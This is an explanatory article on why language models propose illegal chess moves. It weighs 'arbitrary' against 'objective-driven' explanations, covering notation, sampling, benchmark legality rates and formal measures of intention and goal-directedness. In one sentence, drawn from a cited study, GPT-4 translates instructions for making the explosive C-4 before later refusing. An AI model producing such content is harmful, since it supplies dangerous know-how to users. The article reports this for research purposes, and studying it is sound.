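# Why chat models propose illegal chess moves: lack of direction or pursuit of an objective

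## Illegal chess moves and how a language model comes to propose one

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. They are general-purpose systems, but they can play chess in writing. A person or another program describes the position, the model replies with a move, and the opponent answers. Sometimes the model proposes a move that the rules of chess forbid. This happened very often in ChatGPT's first months and still happens, though rarely, with the best models of late 2026.

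Researchers disagree about the cause. Kuo, Hsueh and Tsai, who studied ChatGPT's games in 2023, suggested that either the model has no clear direction and names moves arbitrarily, or it pursues an objective, such as taking a valuable piece, so strongly that it overlooks the rules. Weighing these two possibilities requires some knowledge of chess, how players write down moves, and how a language model produces a move.

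### What makes a move illegal

Each of the 64 squares on a chessboard is named by a letter for its column, or file (a to h, from White's left), and a number for its row, or rank (1 to 8, from White's side). Rooks move along files and ranks, bishops along diagonals, and the queen along all of these. The king moves one square in any direction. A knight jumps two squares along a file or rank and one square sideways. Pawns advance straight ahead and capture diagonally. A player wins by attacking the enemy king so that the opponent has no legal reply.

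The international chess federation, FIDE (2022), defines an illegal move as one that breaks any relevant requirement in its articles on how the pieces move. In the simplest cases, the piece is not on the square it is supposed to move from, or it cannot move that way. For example, White's knight on g1 cannot legally move to g3, two squares straight ahead, because knights never move in a straight line. If White has already moved the pawn from e2 to e4, moving a pawn from e2 again is also illegal because that square is now empty.

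A move can also be illegal because another piece blocks it. Bishops, rooks and queens may not pass over other pieces. In the starting position, White's bishop on f1 cannot go to b5, although b5 lies on its diagonal, because White's pawn stands on e2. Once that pawn moves to e4, the bishop move is legal. A piece also may not land on a square that its own side occupies.

The remaining kind of failure involves the king. A king under attack is "in check", and a player may not make a move that leaves or puts their own king in check. In the diagram below, capital letters are White's pieces (N is a knight, since K is the king), lowercase letters are Black's, and it is White's turn.

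```
8  r n b . k b n r
7  p p p . p p p p
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . . . q . . .
4  . . . . . . . .
3  . . N . . . . .
2  P P P P . P P P
1  R . B Q K B N R
   a b c d e f g h
```

Black's queen on e5 attacks the white king on e1 down the open file. The tempting reply of moving the pawn from d2 to d4, where it would attack the queen, is illegal because it leaves the king in check, even though a pawn may advance two squares on its first move and nothing stands in front of this one. White has to block the check, for instance by moving the bishop to e2. While the queen stays on e5, that bishop cannot leave e2, because that would reopen the file.

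These failures differ in how much of the board a player must check. A player can rule out the knight move by looking only at the knight, but ruling out the pawn push requires looking at a queen and a king that take no part in it. The legality of a few moves also depends on earlier moves. Castling, a joint move of king and rook, is illegal once the king or that rook has moved, even if the piece has since returned to its square. A pawn may capture "en passant" (taking an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares as if it had advanced one) only on the next turn. Two boards that look identical can therefore permit different moves, so the board state includes whose turn it is and which castling and en passant rights remain, as well as where every piece stands.

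### Ways of writing chess down

Human players mostly use standard algebraic notation (SAN), which gives a letter for the piece and the square it moves to, so Nf3 is a knight move to f3. Pawns have no letter, an x marks a capture and a plus sign marks a check. SAN usually omits the starting square, so the reader must work out which knight can reach f3. Chess engines use a notation called UCI, after the Universal Chess Interface, which gives both squares, as in g1f3. *LLM Chess* (2025), a benchmark of language models, uses UCI for all its moves. UCI makes errors easier to study because if a model answers e2e4 when e2 is empty, the move shows which square the error involves, whereas an impossible Nf3 doesn't show which knight was meant to move.

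A game record in Portable Game Notation (PGN) is a numbered list of SAN moves. *LLM chess* (McShane, 2025) includes a game between two language models that begins 1 e4 c5 2 Nf3 d6 3 d4 cxd4. The list doesn't show the board, so a reader has to replay the game from the start to find out that a black pawn now stands on d4 and that White's d-pawn is gone. The replay gets longer with every turn.

A FEN string (for Forsyth–Edwards Notation) describes a single position instead. It runs through the ranks from the eighth down to the first, with digits for runs of empty squares, then adds the side to move, the castling rights, any en passant square and two counters. The position in the diagram comes out as:

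`rnb1kbnr/ppp1pppp/8/4q3/8/2N5/PPPP1PPP/R1BQKBNR w KQkq - 2 4`

A FEN string has no moves to replay, but working out how the pieces line up takes some effort. The queen in "4q3" and the king in "R1BQKBNR" are on the same file, which can only be found by counting to the fifth square of each rank. A PGN record of the same opening would end in Qe5+, where the plus sign marks the check, but the FEN string has no such mark.

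### From probabilities to a move

A language model works in tokens, which are short chunks of text. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The surrounding software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities (this is called sampling), adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A move such as g1f3 may take several tokens, in which case the starting square is fixed before the model produces the destination square.

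A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. If z is a token's score and T the temperature, the token's probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

This example uses the position in the diagram, with invented numbers and each move treated as a single token. At temperature 1, the model gives 60% to the bishop move to e2, 30% to the queen move to e2 and 10% to the illegal pawn push. The pawn push falls to about 2% at temperature 0.5 and rises to about 19% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always takes the top-scoring token. A blog post on Lichess, a free chess site, describes this as the setting at which the same prompt always produces the same output. That is nearly right, though tiny numerical differences between runs can still change the choice when scores are close.

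However, a low temperature does not guarantee legal moves. If the illegal pawn push had been the move with 60%, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would have raised its probability to 78%, and at zero the model would have proposed it every time.

Nothing in this procedure checks moves against the rules. A conventional chess engine works out which moves are legal and chooses among them, whereas a language model samples from possible continuations of the text, which can include illegal moves. Records of real games contain hardly any illegal moves, so training tends to lower their probability, but not to zero. Newer "reasoning" models write out long working before they answer, and may check there whether the move is legal, but that check is also sampled text and can be wrong.

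A separate program can reliably check whether a model's moves are legal. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write such programs for 145 text-based games, including chess, and revise each one whenever the game reported an error. In tests on fresh games, the finished programs produced only legal moves. Chess was among the games that needed the most revision, at 64 rounds. A model that often breaks the rules in play can therefore write code that enforces them, with enough correction. Because the corrections supplied some of the knowledge, the result does not show that the model knew all the rules at the start.

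The software that connects a model to a game, called a "harness", also has to find a move in the reply before anyone can judge the move. A reply is unreadable if it is a refusal, commentary with no move in it, or a move to a non-existent square such as k9. The pawn push d2d4 in the diagram is readable but illegal. Kaggle, Google's platform for data science and AI contests, has a separate retry message in its harness instructions for readable but illegal moves, in which it repeats the attempted move and asks for a legal one.

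Some replies are ambiguous. For example, if two knights can reach d2, one program may count Nd2 as illegal while another counts it as unreadable. Published rates of illegal moves depend partly on such choices.

### How often current models do it

The most recent figures come from *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a website that plays models against chess engines and each other. Each model receives the position as a FEN string and a drawn board, along with the moves so far, and answers in UCI notation. The site publishes the share of moves that were legal on the first attempt. The setting in brackets is how much the model reasons before it answers.

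| Model | Released | Games | Legal on first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | November 2026 | 13 | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | November 2026 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (low) | April 2026 | 47 | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (no thinking) | April 2026 | 20 | 93.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 118 | 99.6% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 204 | 86.9% |
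| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2022 | 299 | 47.8% |

The newest models have played few games, so the gaps between them mean little. At forty moves a game, Gemini 4 Carbon's 99.8% legal-move rate amounts to roughly one illegal attempt across all its games. Small error rates also add up over a game. If every move carried the same independent risk, a model with a 99.5% legal-move rate would make at least one illegal attempt in about 18% of forty-move games, and a model at 98.2% would do so in about half of them.

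Reasoning before the answer usually helps, as with GPT-5.5, although that model did slightly worse at its highest setting (96.8%) than at its lowest. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model that continues text instead of holding a conversation, is unusual in being as reliable as systems three years newer. A model's release date alone therefore does not explain how reliably it proposes legal moves.

Another site, chessbench.ai, publishes a "coherence" score, calculated by multiplying the share of moves that are legal by the share of games with no illegal move. Its July 2026 scores come second-hand from *ChessBench* (2026), a summary that Anthropic's Claude wrote at a blogger's request. GPT-5.4 led with 0.915, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 0.890, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.810, Claude Fable 5 at 0.764 and OpenAI's older o3 at 0.716. The site is unrelated to the ChessBench dataset of 10 million games for training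 chess models, described in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024).

Neither factor can exceed 1, so GPT-5.4 made an illegal move in at most 8.5% of its games and o3 in at most 28.4%. The rates per move are far lower. If each game lasts forty moves and every move carries the same risk, o3's coherence score corresponds to about 99.2% legal moves and Gemini 3.1 Pro's to about 99.5%. The Lichess-scaled table, which comes from a separate test, gives similar figures of 99.2% for o3 and 99.5% to 99.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results don't match for GPT-5.5, whose coherence score corresponds to about 99.7%, well above its highest figure in the table.

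Contests use another measure, the number of games forfeited. In August 2025 Kaggle opened its Game Arena with a chess exhibition among eight models. The organisers, quoted by Chessdom, said the models had text input only, no tools and no validation of their moves. *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* (Pinhata, 2025) reports that a model had four attempts at a legal move and lost the game if all four failed. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, lost all four of its games to o3 this way, none lasting more than eight moves. In some positions its comments gave the right square for every piece but the wrong rule for how a piece moves, and in others they gave the wrong squares. McShane notes that most games in the exhibition ended in checkmate, but Lou and colleagues attribute 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's Game Arena losses to illegal moves.

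Forfeit rates from different tests are hard to compare because the penalties differ widely. Under the FIDE laws, human players normally lose on their second completed illegal move. The Lichess-scaled site also allows a single retry. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allowed up to ten retries and gave the models a list of the legal moves.

Kimi K2 forfeited at Kaggle far more often than its usual error rate would predict if each attempt were independent. On the Lichess-scaled site, 81.5% of its first attempts are legal, over 289 games. If every retry had the same independent chance of being legal, four illegal attempts in a row would occur about once in 850 positions. At Kaggle it happened within eight moves in all four games. The Kaggle prompt may have been harder for the model, but that alone would have to explain a very large gap. More probably, a model that has failed once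 in a position is much more likely than usual to fail there again.

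## The two explanations, and what "arbitrary" and "intent" mean

In *Large Language Models on the Chessboard*, Kuo, Hsueh and Tsai (2023) offer two explanations for ChatGPT's illegal moves, which they call opposed and present as possible root causes, not as findings. The arbitrary-move explanation is that the model ends up "generating arbitrary moves due to a lack of clear direction". The objective-driven explanation is that it has a strong "intent" to achieve an objective and, in pursuing it, "may overlook the rules of the game". They liken this to a human player's wish to capture high-value pieces. They then introduce a score for how often ChatGPT repeated the same illegal move in a position.

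One illegal capture shows why the wording matters. In the diagram, Black's queen on e5 gives check, and White has five legal replies, all of which block the check. Suppose the model answers f3e5, meaning that a knight captures the queen. The move is illegal because f3 is empty. The knight that usually goes there is still on g1. If it were on f3, the capture would be legal and very strong.

### Senses of "arbitrary"

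The model might have named f3e5 by chance in sampling, even though it ranked a legal move highest. Suppose it gives 95% to the bishop move to e2 and 1% to the capture. At temperature 1, the software will pick the capture about once in a hundred tries, and another try will almost certainly produce a legal move. At temperature 0, the software will pick the bishop move every time.

"Lack of clear direction" suggests instead that the model spreads probability almost evenly over many moves. If it gave 5% to each of twenty moves, including the five legal ones, three in four attempts would be illegal. Two illegal attempts in a row would be the same move only one time in fifteen.

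A choice can also be arbitrary in the sense that nobody could give a reason for it, which has little to do with how much the choices vary. Someone who plays the same lottery numbers every week is consistent, but the numbers are still arbitrary. Language models can also repeat themselves without a reason, because text they have just produced can make them more likely to produce it again. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) counted how often a model measured a simulated block before stating its height. They had hoped to treat many measurements as a sign of persistence, but the weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop, and the count could not distinguish looping from deliberate effort.

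### What "intent" could mean

Kuo and colleagues define "intent" as signs that the model is reducing its candidate moves and showing more "faith or determination towards a certain move". Later they write that it simply means the model decides in a "non-random manner", and that it need not lead to better moves. But a player who grabs at a queen because queens are valuable is doing more than choosing from a short list. Applied to f3e5, the word could cover any of these claims:

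- The model's probability sits mostly on a few moves, and f3e5 is one of them.
- The move serves an aim, since it would win the queen if the rules allowed it.
- The model represents that aim, so that something in its internal state or its written working stands for winning the queen and affects which move it names.
- The aim causes the rule to lose out, so that without the prospect of the queen the model would not have moved a knight from an empty square.

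The first item is usually called concentration, which is how much of the model's probability falls on a few moves, whatever the reason. Kuo and colleagues' definition covers only concentration, but their example of taking a valuable piece requires the other items on the list.

None of these claims guarantees the next. A chess program that awards points for the number of squares its pieces attack may bring its queen out early in every game, although nothing in its code mentions doing so. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, a review of experiments on voluntary behaviour, reports that animals apparently perform goal-directed actions with the goal represented in memory, while habits may bring them to the same goal without that representation. A model could also represent the aim of capturing the queen, and even write that it wants the queen, but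 name f3e5 only because it is mistaken about where a knight is. In that case the aim determined the target but did not make the model disregard the rule.

### Formal definitions, applied to the capture

Several researchers have tried to make such words precise enough to test. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention through a what-if question. An agent takes action a with the intention of causing outcome o if another action, a′, would be just as good for the agent once o was certain to follow from that action too. Writing U for the value of the result to the agent, the condition is roughly

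U(a) ≤ U(a′, with o guaranteed)

and o must contain nothing that the condition could do without. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the money were coming anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. A guarantee that the car would be destroyed would not change his mind, so he did not intend that.

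We can compare f3e5 with the bishop move to e2 in an imagined case where Black's queen leaves the board whichever move White names. If the bishop move is then just as good for the model, winning the queen was its reason for the capture. If the capture is still better, the model had some other reason. That reason cannot be ending the check, because the bishop move also ends it.

The harness rejects f3e5, so the queen stays where it is. The model may still have intended to win the queen, since Ward and colleagues judge intention by what the agent believes, and a failed attempt may have looked promising to it. The failure still creates a difficulty for the objective-driven explanation, because on their account an agent can intend only outcomes it believes it can influence. A model that names f3e5 in order to win the queen must therefore believe the move would win it. It may picture a knight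 on f3, leave the rule out, or assume that nobody will enforce it. The objective can explain why the model went for the queen, but the model must also have missed something or been wrong about the board or the rules.

Since a model's picture is hard to inspect, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test: guarantee the outcome and see whether the behaviour changes. They told GPT-4 that its goal was to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead. The test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read naively, this result means GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have made GPT-4 recognise the text, or shifted the balance between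 being helpful and being harmless. The same problem would arise in chess, because removing the queen from e5 also removes the check and changes the text of the position, so a different answer would not prove that the model had intended to capture the queen.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well a supposed goal predicts what a system does. They take all the ways of choosing that favour the goal to some degree and are otherwise as random as possible, find the one that best predicts the system's behaviour, and compare it with blind guessing among N options:

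MEG = E[log π(d) − log(1/N)]

Here d is the system's decision, π(d) is the probability that the best-fitting chooser assigns to it, and E averages over the system's actual decisions. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. A mouse that can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. One that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score with two options.

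Applying this to illegal moves requires an adjustment. A rejected capture leaves the board unchanged, so its real effects are no better than those of any other illegal move. The goal therefore has to be defined by the piece on the destination square. Suppose a model gives 70% to f3e5, which lands on the queen, and splits the rest evenly among nineteen other moves, none of which does. The goal of landing on the queen and the goal of naming f3e5, whatever stands there, then both score 1.50 out of a possible 3.00. Now suppose the queen is on another square, where exactly one of the other nineteen moves would take it, and the model answers as before. Averaged over the two positions, the score for landing on the queen drops to 0.45, while the score for naming f3e5 stays at 1.50.

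MacDermott and colleagues point out that, with a rich enough choice of goals, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. They therefore see little use in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs. So if a model concentrates on one move, that doesn't show it has an aim beyond that move.

Everitt and colleagues object that measures of this kind confuse pursuing a goal with being good at it. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

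GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the system's average performance, R₀ that of random choice, and R* what the system could achieve if it made full use of its abilities, which they estimate from separate subtasks. Take legal play as the goal. If random naming gives 10% legal moves, the model manages 78%, and tests of its board reading and rule knowledge predict 95%, it scores 0.8.

By this standard, f3e5 counts against the model's goal-directedness, provided the model could notice that f3 was empty. Kuo and colleagues would take the same move, repeated, as a sign of strong intent. The two readings conflict only if they refer to the same goal. A model may pursue the queen strongly but pursue its assigned task, playing a legal game of chess, rather weakly.

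Experiments by Everitt and colleagues also suggest that a model could break a rule without pursuing a powerful objective. The models had to build towers from blocks whose heights they could measure only with some error. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor tower. A model that can check whether a chess move is legal but doesn't would fail in much the same way.

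Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure is objective. In reply to MacDermott and colleagues, they argue that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and that behaviour doesn't settle how finely to describe the goal. The aim behind f3e5 might be to capture the queen, to capture any loose piece, or to reach an eventual checkmate. They add that when a maze contains no cheese, wandering at random looks the same as seeking cheese. Likewise, a position in which no valuable piece seems within reach cannot test whether a model aims to capture one. The objection is fair for a single move, but it is weaker when an experimenter moves the queen and compares the answers, because rival goals then predict different moves, even if the exact description of the aim remains unsettled.

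### From repetition to an objective

Getting from repeated illegal moves to the objective-driven explanation takes a chain of steps:

1. In a given position, the model's illegal attempts are often the same move.
2. So its probability is concentrated on a few moves.
3. So it is not choosing arbitrarily.
4. So it is pursuing an objective.
5. So the objective made it overlook the rule.

Inferring concentration from repetition is reasonable if every attempt is a fresh sample from the same text. This was true in the basic version of the ChatGPT study, where the program generated another reply after an illegal one. ChatGPT received no correction between those attempts, so a repeated move was not a refusal to accept one.

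If a model's illegal moves are concentrated on a few options, they are not "arbitrary" in the sense of being spread almost evenly, which is the sense that best fits a lack of clear direction. The model could still favor those options consistently for no reason.

The argument then depends on whether a non-arbitrary choice must be driven by an objective. Even if it must, the last step needs separate evidence. The objective of winning pieces often leads to legal captures, so the evidence would have to show that rule-breaking depends on that objective, for example that the model breaks the rules more often when the target piece is worth more.

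In their discussion, Kuo and colleagues claim only that the model's choice of moves is not random, which the evidence can support. Elsewhere they make a stronger claim based on more repetitive illegal moves, writing that natural language in the conversation can improve the model's "capability to pursue a goal consistently".

Varied illegal moves don't prove that a model lacks an objective, either. A model trying to capture the queen might propose taking it with a knight, then a bishop, then a pawn. Its attempts would rarely repeat, even though they all had the same aim.

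### Board errors and habits

At least two other explanations account for repeated illegal moves without randomness or an unusually strong objective. One is the board-error explanation, in which the move fits a mistaken picture of the board. If the model wrongly places the knight on f3, then f3e5 is the best move, and a careful player with the same picture would choose it every time.

When a model predicts a destination that the piece on the starting square could never reach, *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) takes this as a sign that the model has failed to track which piece is there. The model has more trouble avoiding errors that involve several pieces at once, such as moving through a blocked path or leaving the king exposed.

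Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the mistaken picture directly, using mazes instead of chess. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, they had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes and trained a small network to reconstruct the model's map of the maze from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the steps that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. That figure needs some caution because the reconstructions were blurred and, with only four directions to choose from, some wrong steps will be right on a wrong map by chance. The result is still direct evidence that an agent can take wrong steps while pursuing its goal sensibly.

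Kuo and colleagues suspected that ChatGPT had more trouble following the rules than understanding the board, because illegal moves remained frequent even when the prompts described the board more clearly. But they did not list misreading the board among the root causes, and their repetition score cannot detect it.

The habit explanation is that the model names a move common in similar games without checking that it is legal in the current position. Knights go to f3 in many openings and often capture on e5 from there, so f3e5 is a familiar piece of text. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, along with Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, for moves in three sets of 500 positions. One set came from well-known openings, another from ten random moves by each side, and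 the last from pieces scattered on random squares. Illegal moves became sharply more frequent as the positions became less familiar, although the rules stayed the same. This is a reason to take the habit explanation seriously, since a model that relied on habit would show this pattern. But a model that represents unfamiliar positions less accurately might show it too, so the result does not separate habit from board error.

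A habit learned in training can also look like an objective. Arghal and colleagues put a key in a maze that had no door to unlock. GPT-OSS-20B picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong steps were towards the key. They suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress, which is what keys usually mean in games. An observer unfamiliar with the task would have concluded that getting the key was the model's objective. A model that tends to propose capturing queens may be doing something similar, because game records contain many such captures.

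So the two original explanations do not cover every possibility. The explanations can also combine, since a model's misplacing a knight on f3 does not explain why it chooses the capture over its other moves.

### What each explanation predicts

Animal psychologists have a standard way to tell goal-directed actions from habits. *Hierarchical Action Control* defines an action as goal-directed if it is sensitive both to changes in its causal link to the outcome and to changes in the outcome's value. If a rat's lever-pressing for food is goal-directed, the rat should press less once it no longer wants the food, whereas a rat acting from habit should carry on. The chess equivalent is to change the objective, for instance by telling the model that in this game the player who captures a queen loses. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that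 if the change in value is too weak, goal-directed actions look like habits. An experimenter would therefore have to confirm that the new objective affects the model's legal moves before concluding anything from its illegal ones.

Another possible intervention is to give the model a list of legal moves with the position. All of the explanations allow for some improvement, so improvement alone doesn't distinguish them well. Which errors remain is more informative. The table assumes that each cause works alone and that the model understands its instructions.

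| | Arbitrary-move | Objective-driven | Board-error | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition of illegal moves | Low | High if one move serves the aim, lower if several do | High while the mistaken picture lasts | High where one common move dominates |
| Target | No preference for valuable pieces | Valuable pieces, or whatever else the aim favours | Whatever looks good on the mistaken board | Squares and captures common in similar games |
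| Retry after a warning | Another scattered attempt, legal by luck | Another route to the same target | Another move that fits the same mistaken picture | The next most familiar move |
| Legal-move list | Large drop, since any choice from the list is legal | Drop, with remaining errors at tempting targets | Large drop, even if the picture stays wrong | Drop, with remaining errors on very common moves |
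| Changed objective | Little change | Illegal moves follow the new aim | Different moves, but the same misplaced pieces | Little change |

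## The 2023 ChatGPT study: design, measures and results

Kuo and colleagues studied how well ChatGPT plays chess and what affects its play. They scored the quality and legality of its moves under nine versions of the prompt. They offer two explanations for illegal moves late in the paper, where they compare how often ChatGPT repeated the same illegal move under each version.

All the games used one model, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a version of ChatGPT from March 2023. OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, gives its shutdown date as 13 September 2024, so nobody can rerun the games with it. Later models proposed fewer illegal moves on the single positions that Pleiss and colleagues used. The rate was 74.7% for GPT-3.5, 41.5% for GPT-4o and 33.8% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. These rates are not comparable with the ones below, because a third of the positions had pieces scattered at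 random.

### How the games worked

ChatGPT played Black against Stockfish 15.1, a chess engine far stronger than any human. Each game started in a fresh conversation, with a message asking ChatGPT to act as a rival player and reply with its move and no explanation. The message also gave White's first move, which the study's program picked at random from e4, d4, Nf3 and e3. On later turns, the program picked White's move from Stockfish's top three.

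The two sides exchanged moves in SAN, one message at a time. In the baseline version, ChatGPT never received a FEN string, a drawn board or the full game record in one place, so it had to work out the position from moves spread through the conversation. When ChatGPT proposed an illegal move, the program generated another reply, and it ended the game after ten illegal attempts in a row. Kuo and colleagues do not count unreadable replies separately, so their count of illegal attempts may include some.

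The software sampled at temperature 1 with a "top-p" of 0.9. Top-p sampling ranks the possible next tokens by probability, keeps the top ones until they add up to at least 90%, and picks only from those. In the earlier invented example, the bishop move to e2 had 60%, the queen move 30% and the illegal pawn push 10%. The two legal moves add up to 90%, so the software would never pick the pawn push. The setting therefore removes some of the illegal moves that chance would otherwise produce, but any option above 10% can still be picked.

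These settings follow those in *Watching a Language Model Learning Chess* (Stöckl, 2021), which trained versions of GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on game records and generated moves with a top-p of 0.92. A model that always picks its most probable token often repeats itself, and random sampling reduces this tendency. A top-p limit excludes the rarer tokens, which makes repeats somewhat more likely than when sampling from every possible token.

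The baseline had 1,000 games and each of the eight variations had 400, for a total of 4,200. The paper's discussion gives the total as 3,200, which probably leaves out the baseline, since the eight variations alone add up to that number. The discussion also gives the share of games that reached a normal end, such as checkmate, as only 1.59%. This figure probably leaves out the baseline too, because 51 games out of 3,200 round to it but no whole number of games out of 4,200 does. ChatGPT won no games, and all the games without a normal end stopped after ten illegal attempts in a row.

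### How the study measured illegal moves

The illegal move ratio (IMR) is the share of a game's moves on which ChatGPT made at least one illegal attempt. Let P be 1 for such a move and 0 for any other. For a game of n moves,

IMR = (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ) / n

The program stops prompting for a move as soon as it gets a legal one, so the IMR is also the share of moves on which the first attempt was illegal.

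Retries before legal move (RBLM) is the average number of illegal attempts on those moves where there was at least one. If r is the number of illegal attempts on a move,

RBLM = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ)

Despite its name, the average must also include the runs of ten illegal attempts that ended games, because one version of the prompt averaged 9.33 and a run that ends in a legal move can contain at most nine illegal attempts.

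Kuo and colleagues considered combining the IMR and the RBLM into a single rate, illegal attempts as a share of all attempts, but this would hide whether the illegal attempts were spread over many moves or concentrated on a few. Suppose ChatGPT makes twenty legal moves and nine illegal attempts in a game. The single rate is 31% however the illegal attempts are distributed. But if ChatGPT makes one illegal attempt on each of nine moves, the IMR is 0.45 and the RBLM is 1, while if it makes all nine on a single move, the IMR is 0.05 and the RBLM is 9.

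Neither measure depends on which illegal moves ChatGPT named. For that, the study introduced the move repetition score (MRS). Let m be the number of moves in a game with at least one illegal attempt, aᵢ the number of illegal attempts on the i-th of them, and cᵢⱼ the number of times ChatGPT named the j-th distinct illegal move there. Then

MRS = (1/m) Σᵢ Σⱼ (cᵢⱼ / aᵢ)²

Here are two invented positions from one game, with five illegal attempts in each:

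- In position A, ChatGPT names Nxe4 four times and Bb4 once. The score is (4/5)² + (1/5)² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68.
- In position B, it names Nc6, Bb4, Qd5, Rd8 and exd4 once each. The score is 5 × (1/5)² = 0.20.

The game's MRS is the average of the two, 0.44. If the game had eight moves and ChatGPT got the other six right on the first try, its IMR would be 0.25 and its RBLM would be 5.

The score for a position is the probability that two illegal attempts drawn at random, with replacement, are the same move. Ecologists call this Simpson's index and use it to measure how much a few species dominate a habitat. It equals 1 if all the attempts are the same move (or if there was only one attempt), 0.50 if two moves are equally common, and 1/a if all a attempts differ.

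### Results under the nine prompts

The table gives the averages for each version. Four variations added information or instructions about moves and rules, three asked ChatGPT to reason in words, and one described the board in English.

| Label in the study | Change to the prompt | IMR | RBLM | MRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 0.26 | 6.78 | 0.51 |
| Int-Illegal | A request not to make illegal moves | 0.27 | 6.86 | 0.50 |
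| Int-Rules | A summary of the rules of chess | 0.33 | 7.52 | 0.44 |
| Move-Repeat | The full game record with every move | 0.31 | 5.82 | 0.64 |
| Move-IlgRem | A list of the illegal attempts already made on that move | 0.23 | 9.33 | 0.06 |
| Rsn-Simple | A request to analyse the board and explain the move | 0.34 | 5.84 | 0.63 |
| Rsn-CoT | Step-by-step reasoning, keeping up to eight earlier analyses | 0.37 | 5.82 | 0.59 |
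| Rsn-DropCoT | Step-by-step reasoning, keeping only the latest analysis | 0.40 | 5.31 | 0.63 |
| Dsc-Base | A description of the board in English | 0.47 | 5.02 | 0.60 |

Kuo and colleagues give no margins of error, so small gaps, such as the one between 0.59 and 0.63, may mean nothing.

At baseline, ChatGPT's first attempt was illegal on about 26% of moves. After an illegal first attempt, its next attempts were much more likely to be illegal too. Its runs of illegal attempts averaged 6.78, and most games ended on a run of ten. If every attempt had had the same 26% chance of being illegal, the runs would have averaged about 1.35, and a run of ten would have occurred about once in 700,000 moves.

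Each retry started from the same text, so the explanation must lie in the positions. In most of them ChatGPT found a legal move immediately, but in some it could hardly find one. If all the difficult positions were alike, an average of 6.78 would mean that about 91% of its attempts there were illegal. In those positions the model put most of its probability on illegal moves, rather than favouring a legal move and occasionally missing it in sampling.

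Both IMR and RBLM rose as games went on. Kuo and colleagues suggest this happened because ChatGPT made less and less use of the earlier conversation, which they call attention decay, and because it had trouble with complicated positions. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. They did not measure it in ChatGPT, but cite Stöckl for the finding that GPT-2 gives less weight to moves further back. This support is thin, because Stöckl illustrated the influence of earlier moves with only two positions, and in both of them virtually the whole sequence of moves still affected the prediction. It is also impossible to tell the two reasons apart from these games, because as a game goes on, the record gets longer and Black's position against Stockfish usually gets worse.

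### Asking for legal moves and stating the rules

Adding "Please do not make illegal moves" to the opening message barely changed the three measures, with the IMR going from 0.26 to 0.27. When Kuo and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the rules, it stated every one correctly, several times, but it was failing to apply them in its games.

This result does not favour either of their explanations. A model could fail to follow such a request whether it lacked a clear direction or was focused on a capture. A model that cannot identify its illegal moves also has no way to comply.

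Putting a summary of the rules in the opening message made play worse. The IMR rose to 0.33, the RBLM rose to 7.52, and the average game shrank from 18.79 moves to 13.15. ChatGPT's positions were also worse. Kuo and colleagues used Stockfish to evaluate the games that reached the 20th move, and White's average advantage at that point was 365 hundredths of a pawn with the rules and 253 without them. The MRS fell to 0.44, which means the illegal attempts were more scattered.

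The researchers guess that the text of the rules drew attention away from the moves that determine the board position. If so, the prompt caused a board error, but the study provides no direct evidence for this.

### Repeating the game record

In the Move-Repeat version, each message contained every move so far as well as White's latest one, so ChatGPT no longer had to gather the moves from across the conversation. Games averaged 23.97 moves, longer than under any other prompt, and the RBLM fell to 5.82. The IMR rose to 0.31, however, so ChatGPT made illegal attempts on more moves but recovered more often. Multiplying IMR by RBLM gives roughly 1.8 illegal attempts per move, the same as at baseline.

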